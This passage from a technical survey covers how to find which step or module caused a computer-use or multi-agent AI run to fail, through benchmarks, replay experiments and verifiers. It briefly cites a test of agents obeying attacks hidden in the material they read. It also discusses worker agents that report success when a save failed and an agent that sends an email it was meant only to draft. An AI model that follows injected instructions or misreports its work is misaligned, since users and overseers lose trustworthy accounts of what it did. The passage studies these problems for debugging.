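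A computer-use agent's trace also needs screenshots. In their audit of benchmark verdicts, Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model judge 150 recorded failures with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. GPT-5.5 found 14 runs in which the agent had done the task but the scoring script had wrongly rejected it when it had screenshots, and eight when it didn't. Dong and colleagues also recommend keeping actions, observations, tool inputs and outputs, timestamps and changes of state.

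When an agent is split into modules, the record of a run also needs to include the handoffs, with the files and machine state each worker received. In Koh and colleagues' system, a trace built only from the modules' messages would omit the missing-file warning, and a developer would probably blame the manager for the whole failure.

### Injected errors and the clues they leave

Benchmarks of this kind depend on labels, and TraceElephant's annotators sometimes disagreed too. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement score was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement may also fall as runs grow longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the agreement score was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on runs averaging 120. The longer runs were programming tasks, so length may not be the only reason.

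*Who&When Pro* (Liu et al., 2026) avoids the problem by creating failures whose origin is known. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it keeps only errors that turn success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, in text, images and video. The labels come from the injected errors rather than an annotator's opinion. They can still be wrong, because the agent generates new steps after the injection and may fail for an unrelated reason. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some of the runs have several acceptable answers.

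An injected error can differ from a natural one in ways that make it easy to find. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games about household tasks. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to put away before finding it. Recognising this mistake should require reading an earlier step, which records that the book is not there. But a simple word-counting classifier that scored each step separately picked the erroneous step in all 311 runs. Its largest weights were on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". On 3,276 runs by another system, it found 95.2% of the errors from the agent's written reasoning alone.

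ALFAgent's runs contain an even simpler clue. In 310 of the 311, the step with the injected error is the last one with written reasoning, because the steps the agent generated afterwards have none. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning therefore almost always finds the error, without using what any step says.

General-purpose judges did not rely on these clues. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 in 56.3%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, so that the reasoning no longer stopped there, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most nine points. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points after the same change. A developer who chose a judge by its score would pick one of these trained models, and that model would rely on a clue that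 real failures don't contain.

Xu and Gao's results on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected errors with natural ones, suggest the same thing. A classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The natural failures mostly came from different kinds of task than the injected ones, which may explain part of the gap.

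It is hard to say how far attribution has improved since May 2025 because the tasks and traces differ. The best step accuracy has risen from 14.2% to about 30% on natural failures with full traces, and to nearly 60% on one set of injected failures. Newer models have not obviously helped, as Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the much older GPT-4.1. ALFAgent is a single agent, so its runs test only whether a judge can find the step. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) counts 1,750 multi-agent runs among the benchmark's text traces, out of 6,257 in total.

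### CUADebug's diagnoses of computer-use failures

None of these benchmarks is mainly about operating a screen. *CUADebug*, published in August 2026, is. Its 204 failed OSWorld runs come from agents based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet (144 runs), Gemini 2.5 Pro (30) and Qwen 3.5 (30). Annotators assigned each failure to one of five categories:

| Category | Question the annotators asked | Failures |
|---|---|---|
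| Reasoning and control | Did the agent choose, keep or revise the wrong plan? | 110 |
| Perception | Did it misunderstand what was on the screen? | 36 |
| Grounding and interaction | Did it intend the right operation but aim or perform it badly? | 25 |
| External or system | Did the environment, a tool or the benchmark block valid progress? | 13 |
| Others | None of the above | 20 |

The categories have 30 subtypes in total. Before any discussion, the two annotators agreed on the category in 94.6% of cases, the subtype in 85.8%, and the step in 85.8%.

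Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also built an automatic debugger that searches the trace with tools. Like the annotators, it works backwards from the failed result. For each step it opens, it receives the action, the agent's reasoning, and the screenshots from before and after, so it can compare what the agent intended with what happened. It writes a short note on the step, which stays in its context after the screenshots are gone. At the end it submits a step, a category and subtype, the evidence and a suggested correction. The comparison method reads the text of the whole trace and a few recent screenshots in one pass. On the 144 Claude runs, the two methods agreed with the human labels as follows:

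| Model doing the debugging | Category, one pass → debugger | Exact step | Subtype and exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% → 53.5% | 20.8% → 29.2% | 11.1% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44.4% → 57.6% | 23.6% → 25.0% | 7.6% → 14.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.3% → 61.1% | 22.2% → 29.2% | 4.9% → 15.3% |

The debugger helped all three models, but four out of five of its complete diagnoses were still wrong in some respect. The category figures are less impressive than they look, because 76 of these 144 failures belong to reasoning and control, and a debugger that gave every failure that label would be right 52.8% of the time. Gemini got only one more run right than that. On the runs by the other two agents, the debugger sometimes did worse than the single pass, though these results are noisy because there were 30 runs per agent.

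### Why wrong diagnoses help and right ones often fail

The test in which the Claude agent restarted each of its 144 failed runs one step before the mistake also included other kinds of guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the machine diagnoses.

| Guidance for the second attempt | Tasks completed, of 144 | Original mistake repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (13.9%) | 31 |
| The agent's own diagnosis | 22 (15.3%) | 36 |
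| Machine diagnosis | 41 (28.5%) | 65 |
| Machine diagnosis with a memory of earlier failures | 43 (29.9%) | 67 |
| Human diagnosis | 46 (31.9%) | 75 |

The machine diagnosis identified the right step in only 29.2% of the runs, yet it led to almost as many completed tasks as the human one. One reason is that 47.9% of the wrong answers were within two steps of the human label. Another is that a correction can help even if the step is wrong. Suppose the agent typed a phone number in the wrong row at step 40, but the diagnosis places the mistake at step 37 and includes advice to check the restaurant's name before typing. The second attempt starts at step 36, so the agent has this advice when it reaches the same cell. If the diagnosis places the mistake at step 45 instead, the wrong number is already in the sheet when the agent starts again, but the agent can overwrite it. If the mistake were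 sending an email, starting again after that step would not help.

A second experiment supports the view that the advice itself matters. The agent continued from the end of its failed 50-step run, so nobody had to choose a restart point. It completed 18 tasks without a diagnosis, 31 with the machine diagnosis and 42 with the human diagnosis. Accurate diagnosis seems to have mattered more than in the first experiment, perhaps because the agent had to find and undo the damage.

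Neither experiment included a plausible but false diagnosis, so some of the gain may come from receiving any detailed outside account of the failed run. The conditions also differed in prompt wording. In the first experiment, the restart point came from the diagnosis itself in the plain machine diagnosis condition, and from the human label in the others. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of diagnosis quality.

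Even with a correct diagnosis from a human, the agent failed to repair the original mistake in 69 of 144 runs. Telling a model which cell to click doesn't make it click more accurately, and no advice helps when the environment is at fault. The agent repaired the mistake in the other 75 runs but completed only 46 tasks, so at least 29 of those runs failed for another reason. One would expect this when a run contains two errors and either one is enough to make it fail.

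The paper gives a higher number, saying that a new critical error followed the repair in 46 of the 75 runs. This is probably a labelling mistake, because 46 is also the number of completed tasks, and the two counts are equal or differ by one for every kind of guidance in both experiments.

### Functions that are not components

*CUADebug* calls its categories "modules", but they are functions that a reader infers from the trace. The agents it studied appear to be single models that both reason and act. A grounding error means the agent stated the right intention but clicked in the wrong place, and there may be no separate grounder for the developer to replace.

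In a divided agent, the same wrong click would also require checking the planner's message to the grounder. If the planner wrote "click the phone cell" without naming a restaurant, the grounder acted reasonably even though it picked the wrong row, and the fault lies in the message. A label based only on the intention and the click would not show this.

The list of functions also depends partly on the analyst. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had a model invent categories as it read the failures in four random orders. The four schemes shared no subtype names, though they overlapped somewhat in meaning. Dong and colleagues used another scheme for the 122 failures in their audit that were actually the agent's fault. They attributed 39.3% to checking and feedback, 35.2% to planning, and 13.9% to execution. The most common single problem was repeating an action that had no effect, as when an agent clicked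 "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. *CUADebug* has no top-level category for checking and puts misjudged progress and failed self-correction under reasoning and control, so a developer deciding whether to add a verifier would learn more from Dong and colleagues' scheme.

There appears to be no failure attribution benchmark for computer-use agents with separate planners, grounders and verifiers. TraceElephant comes fairly close. It includes 91 failures of Magentic-One, which has a web-browsing module, but the tasks are mostly question answering rather than work in desktop programs.

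The other near match is *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, September 2026), which gave 13 phone agents the same tasks in different apps, such as setting an alarm in several clock apps. Two of the agents pair a large planner model with a separate grounder. A judging model sorted 4,529 failed runs by type of failure: planning, grounding, mixed planning and grounding, execution or tools, environment or evaluator, and unknown. A second model relabelled the same runs, and people labelled 559 of them as a check.

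The mixed label is a sensible alternative to attributing a failure to one module. In an unfamiliar clock app, an agent might look for the alarm under the wrong tab and also mistake the timer icon for the alarm icon. A judge that had to choose between planning and grounding would leave out one of these errors. But a developer can't tell from "mixed" which step failed, or whether both errors need repair or correcting either would be enough. The label would be more useful alongside a list of minimal repair sets.

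Labeling a failure as a planning error also doesn't show that a better plan would have helped. Tran and colleagues gave five of the agents a list of subgoals in advance, written without any knowledge of the app. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories of app and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. The subgoals may have been poor, but they also couldn't specify where to find the controls in an unfamiliar app.

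### Failures that belong to no module

Sometimes a run is judged a failure even though no module failed. Besides OSWorld-Verified, Dong and colleagues' audit covered four benchmarks of web tasks. Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these the agent had done the task, and in seven the task was impossible as set.

The errors varied by benchmark. On WebArena, the scripts rejected acceptable answers in five of 23 runs, including one in which the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, five of 23 tasks were broken. In one, a restaurant search met an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA on another. On WorkArena, which checks records in a business database, none of the 24 verdicts was clearly wrong.

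These errors can carry over into attribution benchmarks. TraceElephant takes 29 of its failures from AssistantBench, and its annotators had to name a responsible component for each. *CUADebug* uses OSWorld and assigns 6.4% of its failures to external causes, while Dong and colleagues found 17.5% of their OSWorld verdicts wrong. The samples differ and Dong and colleagues' is small, but *CUADebug* may blame agents for some work they did correctly. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) takes the safer approach of excluding failures the agent had not caused, which removed 12 of 100 failed runs.

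It therefore makes sense to check whether a failure is genuine before looking for the module responsible. Checking this is also easier. Dong and colleagues' two judging models had an agreement score of 0.71 on whether a failure was genuine, but only 0.41 on what kind of failure it was.

### What one failed run cannot settle

Even a complete trace may not show why a run failed. If the agent clicks Save and nothing changes, the button may be broken, the click may have missed, or the change may have happened in a part of the window the screenshot doesn't include. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu et al., 2026) studies this problem in agents that test newly written web software. The software works if at least one sequence of actions reaches the goal, so a failed run rules out only the sequence the agent tried.

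Their method reads the trace to find a promising point to resume from and a likely reason for the failure. The agent can then take another route to the same goal, reveal hidden parts of the page by scrolling or opening menus, or repeat the action to see whether it fails again. In one example, the agent had to upvote a post in a particular forum. It failed on the home page, and a plain retry failed there in the same way. The guided attempt found the post and raised its vote count from 1500 to 1501.

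If a new attempt succeeds, the method concludes that the software works and the agent was at fault. If it fails, suspicion of the software rises from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ stands for how likely such an attempt is to fail even when the software works. The method starts at $p = 0.5$. If another route fails ($\gamma = 0.6$), suspicion rises to 0.625. If revealing hidden parts of the page also fails ($\gamma = 0.5$), it rises to 0.77, which is above the threshold of 0.7, and the method reports a defect. Hong and colleagues set these values by hand and do not treat the result as a true probability.

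When the software worked but the agent had reported a defect, two rounds of this method corrected 59.6% of the errors on one benchmark and 62.1% on another, compared with 28.1% and 46.2% for two plain retries. But the method also reversed some correct defect reports, 26 of 186 on the first benchmark and 11 of 73 on the second, presumably because it sometimes accepted a success that had not happened.

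*DiagEval* distinguishes only between the agent and the software. It would count both a planner's unworkable plan and a grounder's missed click as agent failures, so a developer would still have to find out which module to repair.

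## Finding the responsible module by rerunning with one part changed

The trace of the email to Ana shows that the manager left out "draft, do not send". It doesn't show that the worker would have saved a draft if it had received those words, since models sometimes ignore instructions in their context. To test this, a developer can restore the system to the moment before the manager wrote the instruction, then run it from there several times with the missing words added and several times without them. If the agent saves a draft much more often with the added words, the omission mattered.

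### How a replay works

To change step 60 of a run, the developer has to get the system back to the end of step 59. Restarting the task won't do this, because the models will make different choices. Luan and colleagues therefore record the request and result of every model call and tool call. During replay, they restart the system, check that each request matches the recorded one, and return the recorded result. At the step they want to test, they make their change, and all later calls go to the live model and tools.

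The same failure recurred in 80.78% of these replays, compared with about 68% of complete reruns. Only 52.43% of the failures recurred in all three replays, so keeping the first part of the run unchanged removes some of the randomness but leaves much of it. One targeted change repaired 20.15% of the 536 failures, about three times as many as the best method that restarted the whole task.

The developer can correct one action, edit a message between modules, or replace a whole module, for instance by having a person choose where to click. If the task succeeds after a module is replaced, that shows the replacement can fix the failure, but not necessarily that the original module caused it, because a better module can compensate for another's mistake. For example, a more careful mail worker might ask the user before sending, and so prevent a failure caused by the manager's faulty instruction.

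### Why one rerun proves little

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often an agent recovers by luck. Canale and Soulis restarted each of 62 failed runs at a randomly chosen step and changed nothing. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though they had selected runs that almost always failed again when restarted from one particular step.

Suppose a developer makes an irrelevant change to an agent like this and reruns it once. The change will seem to work more than a quarter of the time. If the developer tries five irrelevant changes, with one rerun each, the chance that at least one seems to work is

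$$1 - 0.723^5 \approx 0.80$$

A single rerun can also fail even when the repair is good. If the right correction raises the success rate from 27.7% to 60% (the 60% is an invented figure), a single rerun still fails 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 34 reruns with the correction and 34 without it.

### Redrawing one step at a time

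In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah treats a run as a structural causal model. In such a model, each event depends on earlier ones through a fixed mechanism, and an experimenter can set one event by hand while leaving the other mechanisms alone. Shah writes the run as

$$\tau = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_n, o_n), y], \qquad a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is everything the agent can see at step $k$, $a_k$ is the action it samples from its policy $\pi$, $o_k$ is what the tool returns, and $y$ is a score for the outcome. The experimenter can force a different action, replace what a tool returned, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. The experimenter can also resample the action from the same model, which is the basis of the method. The experimenter then runs the agent onward from that point many times, and the share of bad outcomes shows how much the outcome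 depended on that step.

Redrawing a step also redraws every later step, so Shah selects the latest step with a detectable effect. Suppose the agent opens a browser tab at step 1, then either sends the email or saves a draft at step 2, each half the time. If it sent the email, which was the failure, redrawing either step avoids that failure half the time, because redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2. The rule correctly selects step 2, since redrawing any later step has no effect.

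But the number of reruns determines which effects are detectable. For example, at the last step an agent may have a 3% chance of rechecking a wrong phone number in a restaurant sheet. Ten reruns of that step will probably produce no successes, but 500 will produce about 15, and the rule will then select the last step even though the mistake happened much earlier. Developers should therefore also set a minimum effect size.

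Shah estimates Shapley values to divide responsibility between steps. This version holds some steps at what they were in the failed run, redraws the rest, and measures the chance of failure. One test used an artificial system that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The total effect Shah gives for it, 0.91, implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so the chances of failure are:

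| Steps held as they were | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Holding the first step adds 0.21 if the second step is free to vary and 0.70 if the second is also held. The average is 0.455, and it is the same for the second step. Shah's program sampled orders at random and estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and almost zero for an irrelevant third step. Redrawing each step separately would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the total.

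These tests show that the estimates are correct when the causal structure is known. Shah tested the method only on artificial systems, and the agent demonstrations use mock tools that have no outside effects.

### Testing a diagnosis by its effect

*ReplayRCA* uses replay to score diagnoses made by language models. The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issue refunds, correct stock levels and write to customers. The diagnosing model reads the whole trace of a failed run, which averages 66 steps, and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matches the original. It then carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues alone five times. As a control, the agent also continues five times after its own original action at the same step.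 The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates.

In one run, the agent was supposed to compensate a customer for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email at step 43. The 13 diagnosing models proposed these repairs:

| Replacement | Models | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 5 of 5 (seven models) or 4 of 5 (two) | 1 of 5 |
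| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a larger amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the control at step 42, the agent kept its original refund, wrote the email again, and succeeded three times out of five, which shows how much luck was involved. The larger refund was wrong and made success impossible. Without the control, the two repairs at step 34 would also be harder to judge, because we wouldn't know how often the agent recovers from there on its own.

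Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, 32.3. This ranking means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the Claude models ran below their highest effort setting. A more informative result is that a single well-chosen action repairs about half of these failures. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

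A diagnosis can score well without finding the origin of a failure. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can lead to success, so both count as good answers. The benchmark's agents also work alone, so it tests whether a model can find a useful step to correct, not whether it can tell a planner's fault from a grounder's.

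*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests diagnoses of failures in agents made of several modules. The system splits a trace wherever the orchestrator makes a new plan, because each plan can fail for its own reasons. For each part, a model names a suspected module and step, then rewrites either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction to a worker, and the run continues from there. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. With a different agent framework on maths problems, it recovered 49% of failures.

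The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspected causes and left the rest undecided. A failed rerun counts against a diagnosis only if the agents carried out the edit. For example, if the orchestrator tells a worker to use a site's calendar and the worker keeps scrolling, the rerun hasn't tested whether the calendar would have helped.

Ma and colleagues used replay partly because they doubted the human labels in the Who&When benchmark. They reviewed 29 of its failures and judged the labels on 14 of them uncertain. In one run, the orchestrator told the web worker to click a control that did not exist, and the worker clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Both modules erred, but the benchmark allows only one answer. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the cases with clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones.

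DoVer has its own bias because it edits only what the orchestrator writes. If a worker can't search within a page, DoVer can change the orchestrator's instruction so that the worker scrolls instead. The task may then succeed, but that doesn't show the original instruction was wrong. Determining which module was responsible would also require a rerun with the original instruction and a more capable worker.

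### Failures that need two repairs

When a run contains two errors that are each enough to make it fail, changing one event at a time can't reveal the repair, because the run still fails after each single correction.

Li and colleagues tested this in simulated systems where one module passes work to two others and a fourth combines their results. Each of the 90 failures had between 6 and 14 messages that might need repair. In a third of the failures, one message was faulty. In another third, two messages both needed repair, and in the rest, repairing either of two messages was enough. Replaying each failure with one message repaired at a time found every correct answer in the first and last groups, but none in the group that needed both repairs.

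Testing every message and every pair found all the answers but took 56.3 replays per failure on average. Li and colleagues reduced this to 25.3, and still found all the answers, by using a graph of which messages depend on which. They skip messages that could not have affected the result. They also test a pair only if the messages come from different modules, neither depends on the other, and their effects meet later in the run. If repairing one message is enough, they skip every pair that contains it. Exact Shapley values for the same failures took 3,285 replays on average to calculate.

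These shortcuts suit modules that work side by side, such as two workers researching different restaurants, but not a planner and a grounder, because the grounder acts on what the planner wrote. Li and colleagues included 30 failures with two faulty messages in sequence, and their method gave no answer for any of them. The method also depends on a complete graph. When the researchers hid 10% of the graph's connections, the share of failures with a fully correct answer fell from 100% to 55%.

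The experiment supplied a correct version of every message, which a developer would have to write. The number of pairs also grows quickly. For a run with 300 events, testing every event and every pair takes

$$1 + 300 + \frac{300 \times 299}{2} = 45{,}151$$

different replays, even before repeating any of them. In practice, a developer would have to use the trace to pick a few suspects and test those in combination.

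### Whether every attribution needs a rerun

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished trace can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. For example, failed runs often have long histories, but hard tasks produce both long histories and failures. They propose saving the system mid-run, changing only the history the agent receives, and letting the run continue.

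They illustrate the danger with ActBench, a test of whether agents obey attacks hidden in the material they read. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the attacks that led to unsafe actions. This doesn't show that they are the most dangerous source, because they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between services and local files.

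Which change to make depends on the explanation under test:

- If an error in the history is the suspected cause, the experimenter replaces it with a correct entry. The summary "email it to Ana" becomes "prepare a draft to Ana".
- If the source of a message matters, its words stay the same but the label changes, so that a web page's text appears to come from the user.
- If length is the suspected cause, harmless text of the same length takes the place of the real history.
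- To find out whether an error could cause such a failure, the experimenter inserts it into a history that didn't have it.

Under the proposed reporting standard, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should either provide this kind of evidence for that failure or use a less demanding method that has already proved accurate on a representative set of failures tested by intervention. They should also report a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely a restored system matches the original.

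The certificate is worthwhile because identical-looking snapshots can behave differently, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot left out the position of the random number generator, so every copy had the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Once they saved that position too, all 24 states matched the original.

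This result supports checking a restored run against the original, not just against other copies. It doesn't show how often poor restoration leads to a wrong diagnosis. The final score didn't change in any of the comparisons, and a fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions. *ReplayRCA*'s check of every earlier result would catch many restoration errors, but it might miss a difference that affects only later steps.

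Exact replay is often impossible when the model runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such service, and none of four repeated answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated answers matched. For hosted models, they therefore allow a statistical comparison that uses enough repeats to show that the original and restored systems behave alike within a margin chosen in advance.

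The main objection is the amount of computation required. A run on OSWorld 2.0 averages 318 tool calls with Claude Opus 4.7, so testing one suspected cause by continuing from the middle 34 times with a correction and 34 times without it would take about 10,800 calls. Having a model read the trace once takes a small fraction of that computation. The full standard seems reasonable for a paper that claims to explain why agents fail, but too demanding for every failure a developer looks into. For everyday work, the developer could read the trace, test the most likely cause, and do more reruns only when a wrong repair would have serious consequences.

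Allowing methods that need less compute makes the standard more practical, as long as the failures used to test them resemble real ones. If the test uses only injected errors, a method could pass by relying on clues that natural failures lack. Xu and Gao's small trained models relied on such clues.

### What a snapshot can restore

The replay experiments described so far mostly took place in systems that researchers could reset. Computer-use agents often act on systems they can't reset. A snapshot of the agent's virtual machine saves its memory and disk, but much of the restaurant task happens elsewhere:

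| Part of the task | Does the snapshot restore it? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, open windows and half-typed text | Yes | Save the disk and memory together |
| Restaurant websites | No, except for pages already loaded | Use saved copies of the sites |
| Email sent to Ana | No | Use a test mail server that delivers nothing |
| Online documents and shopping carts | No | Use test accounts and reset them |
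| Logins | Only the part stored on the machine | Log in again before continuing |
| Timing of notifications and page loads | Not reliably | Control the clock, or repeat the run many times |

Blocking delivery is essential in the email example, because otherwise every failed rerun sends Ana another message. The weakness of saved websites is that they contain only the pages somebody saved. If a correction leads the agent to run a new search, the copy may have no results for it, and the rerun will fail for a reason unrelated to the correction.

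Luan and colleagues' recordings help with the steps before the change, since the software can return an old search result without searching again. But after the change the agent takes real actions, and their guarantee holds only if the developer has reset, isolated or restored everything outside the system. For example, a recorded screenshot of a booking form isn't enough if the agent's next action is to click a button on that form. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on this kind of comparison.

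Even on one machine, restoring part of the state can fail unnoticed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the database files of a simulated set of apps, the software kept using a copy in memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they had compared the restored data with the original. The same can happen with a spreadsheet program if the developer restores the file while an old version is open.

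### Separating a context fault from other faults

Some questions can be answered without having the agent act. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) presents ContextEvo, a system that improves how an agent manages its context. To test whether a bad decision came from missing or poorly presented information, ContextEvo keeps the earlier steps fixed and edits only the context for that decision. It then asks the model for its next action several times with each version and compares the answers, without needing to carry out any of the actions.

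Take the single agent whose summary lost the words "draft, do not send", and suppose it clicked Send at step 90. The developer restores the words to the context and asks for the next action 20 times with and without them. With invented numbers, these are some of the possible results:

| Chooses Send without the words | Chooses Send with them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The summary lost information the model would have used |
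| 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The model ignores the instruction even when it has it |
| 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The recorded click was an unlucky choice |

If the model chose to save a draft but the program sent the email anyway, the fault is in the software or the execution of the click, and editing the model's context won't help. In an agent split into a manager and workers, rerunning the mail worker with the missing constraint restored would show whether the omission mattered. The trace would then show whether the constraint was dropped by the manager, a summary or the software connecting the manager to the worker.

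ContextEvo uses the results to change how the agent formats tool output, summarises its history and shares information with other modules. On 46 long tasks in a command-line terminal, the full system scored 44.8% and a version without replay scored 41.1%. Removing replay lowered the score from 43.1% to 35.3% on tasks the system had not learned from, but raised it slightly on the tasks it had learned from. Replay may have helped the system reject changes that suited only the tasks it had already worked on, although there were few tasks.

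*Beyond Skill Evolution* acknowledges that the test measures only the next action. For example, an agent may save a draft at step 90 and still send it at step 95. The experiments covered terminals, programming and web search, so nobody has shown how well the test works when the context is mostly screenshots.

### Attribution as a training signal

Developers who train modules together also need to work out how each module affected the result. The simplest approach is to give every module the same reward, based on the final result. If the grounder puts a phone number in the wrong row, training discourages the planner's good plan as well as the grounder's bad click. These errors may average out over many runs, but learning is slow because each module's reward depends partly on what the others did.

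Counterfactual credit reduces this problem. Liu and Li's method, C3, fixes the history before one module's decision, samples alternative messages or actions from that module, and compares how the rest of the task turns out. If the team succeeds more often after one of these alternatives, training can encourage it. C3 is a form of replay that uses the results to adjust a model instead of explaining one failure.

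In *CODA*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach and train only the planner of their agent for scientific software. The planner describes each step, and an executor turns the description into a click or keystroke. The researchers judged that the executor already followed good plans well and that the planner was limiting the system's performance. Keeping the executor fixed also reduced the amount of training data they needed.

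At each training step, the planner writes several possible plans for the same screen, and the executor turns each one into an action. The reward $r^{(i)}$ for plan $i$ depends on whether its action is of the right type and how close it comes to a known good action. Training then compares it with the rewards for the other plans:

$$A^{(i)} = \frac{r^{(i)} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The planner becomes more likely to write such a plan if $A^{(i)}$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward comes from the executor's action but is used to train only the planner.

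After this training, separate planners for four programs succeeded in 14.4% of attempts on average. A single planner trained on 770 of their successful runs reached 21.0%. Sun and colleagues report separate scores for the planner's and executor's original models, 7.6% and 5.1%, so some of the gain may come from pairing the two models. The known good actions are also unreliable, because a judging model selected the runs they came from. In a test on one benchmark, only 69.5% of the runs that the judge's best version accepted had succeeded.

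The formula also shows why the reward can't identify which module was at fault. Suppose the planner correctly writes "click the phone cell in the third row" and the executor clicks the one in the fourth. If the executor makes the same mistake with every plan in the group, the rewards are equal and the planner learns nothing. If it makes the mistake with only one plan, the planner learns to avoid that plan, although nothing was wrong with it. If the executor does better with "click cell C3", the planner learns to write that instead, and the pair works better because the planner has adapted to a weakness in the executor. To find out which module was at fault in the original run, the developer would still have to keep the first plan and try a different executor.

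## When one module should believe another's report

In the restaurant task, the spreadsheet worker clicks Save and reports "saved restaurants.xlsx". The manager must then decide whether to give the file to the mail worker. But the worker may have reported "saved" only because it issued the click. The file may be unchanged if the click missed the button or opened a dialogue box asking for a format. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the same example and point out that one such unnoticed failure can decide the outcome of a run.

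Trust in a report can be defined as the probability that the report is true, given the evidence the receiving module has. The word "saved" is weak evidence, since the worker would probably write it whether or not the file was saved. A screenshot taken after the click is better evidence, and opening the file from the disk and counting forty filled cells is better still.

Trust is separate from permission to act. The manager could be 99% sure that the email to Ana is correct and still have no permission to send it. But the stakes affect how much trust the manager needs. If it attaches a bad sheet to a draft, the user can still catch the mistake, so 80% confidence may be enough, while an irreversible step requires more.

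### How much a check adds

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose workers succeed at 60% of their subtasks but report success every time. Their reports alone then deserve a trust of 60%. Now add a verifier that accepts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. The probability that an accepted result is right is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.82$$

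The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds of success by three (0.9 divided by 0.3). If a second verifier with the same error rates also accepts, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds triple again and trust rises to 93%. If the second verifier always repeats the first one's verdict, trust stays at 82%.

A second check also raises the share of successful results that are rejected, from 10% with one verifier to 19% when both must accept.

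The success rate of the workers matters as much as the verifier:

| Workers succeed | Trust without a verifier | After one acceptance | After two independent acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 30% | 56% | 79% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 82% | 93% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 96% | 99% |

So the same verdict from the same verifier is worth less on hard tasks, which is where the manager most needs it.

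### How accurate verifiers are

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured these error rates on web tasks. Its benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, contains runs by a small agent, Fara-7B, with human judgements of whether each run succeeded. Experts at Microsoft labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106.

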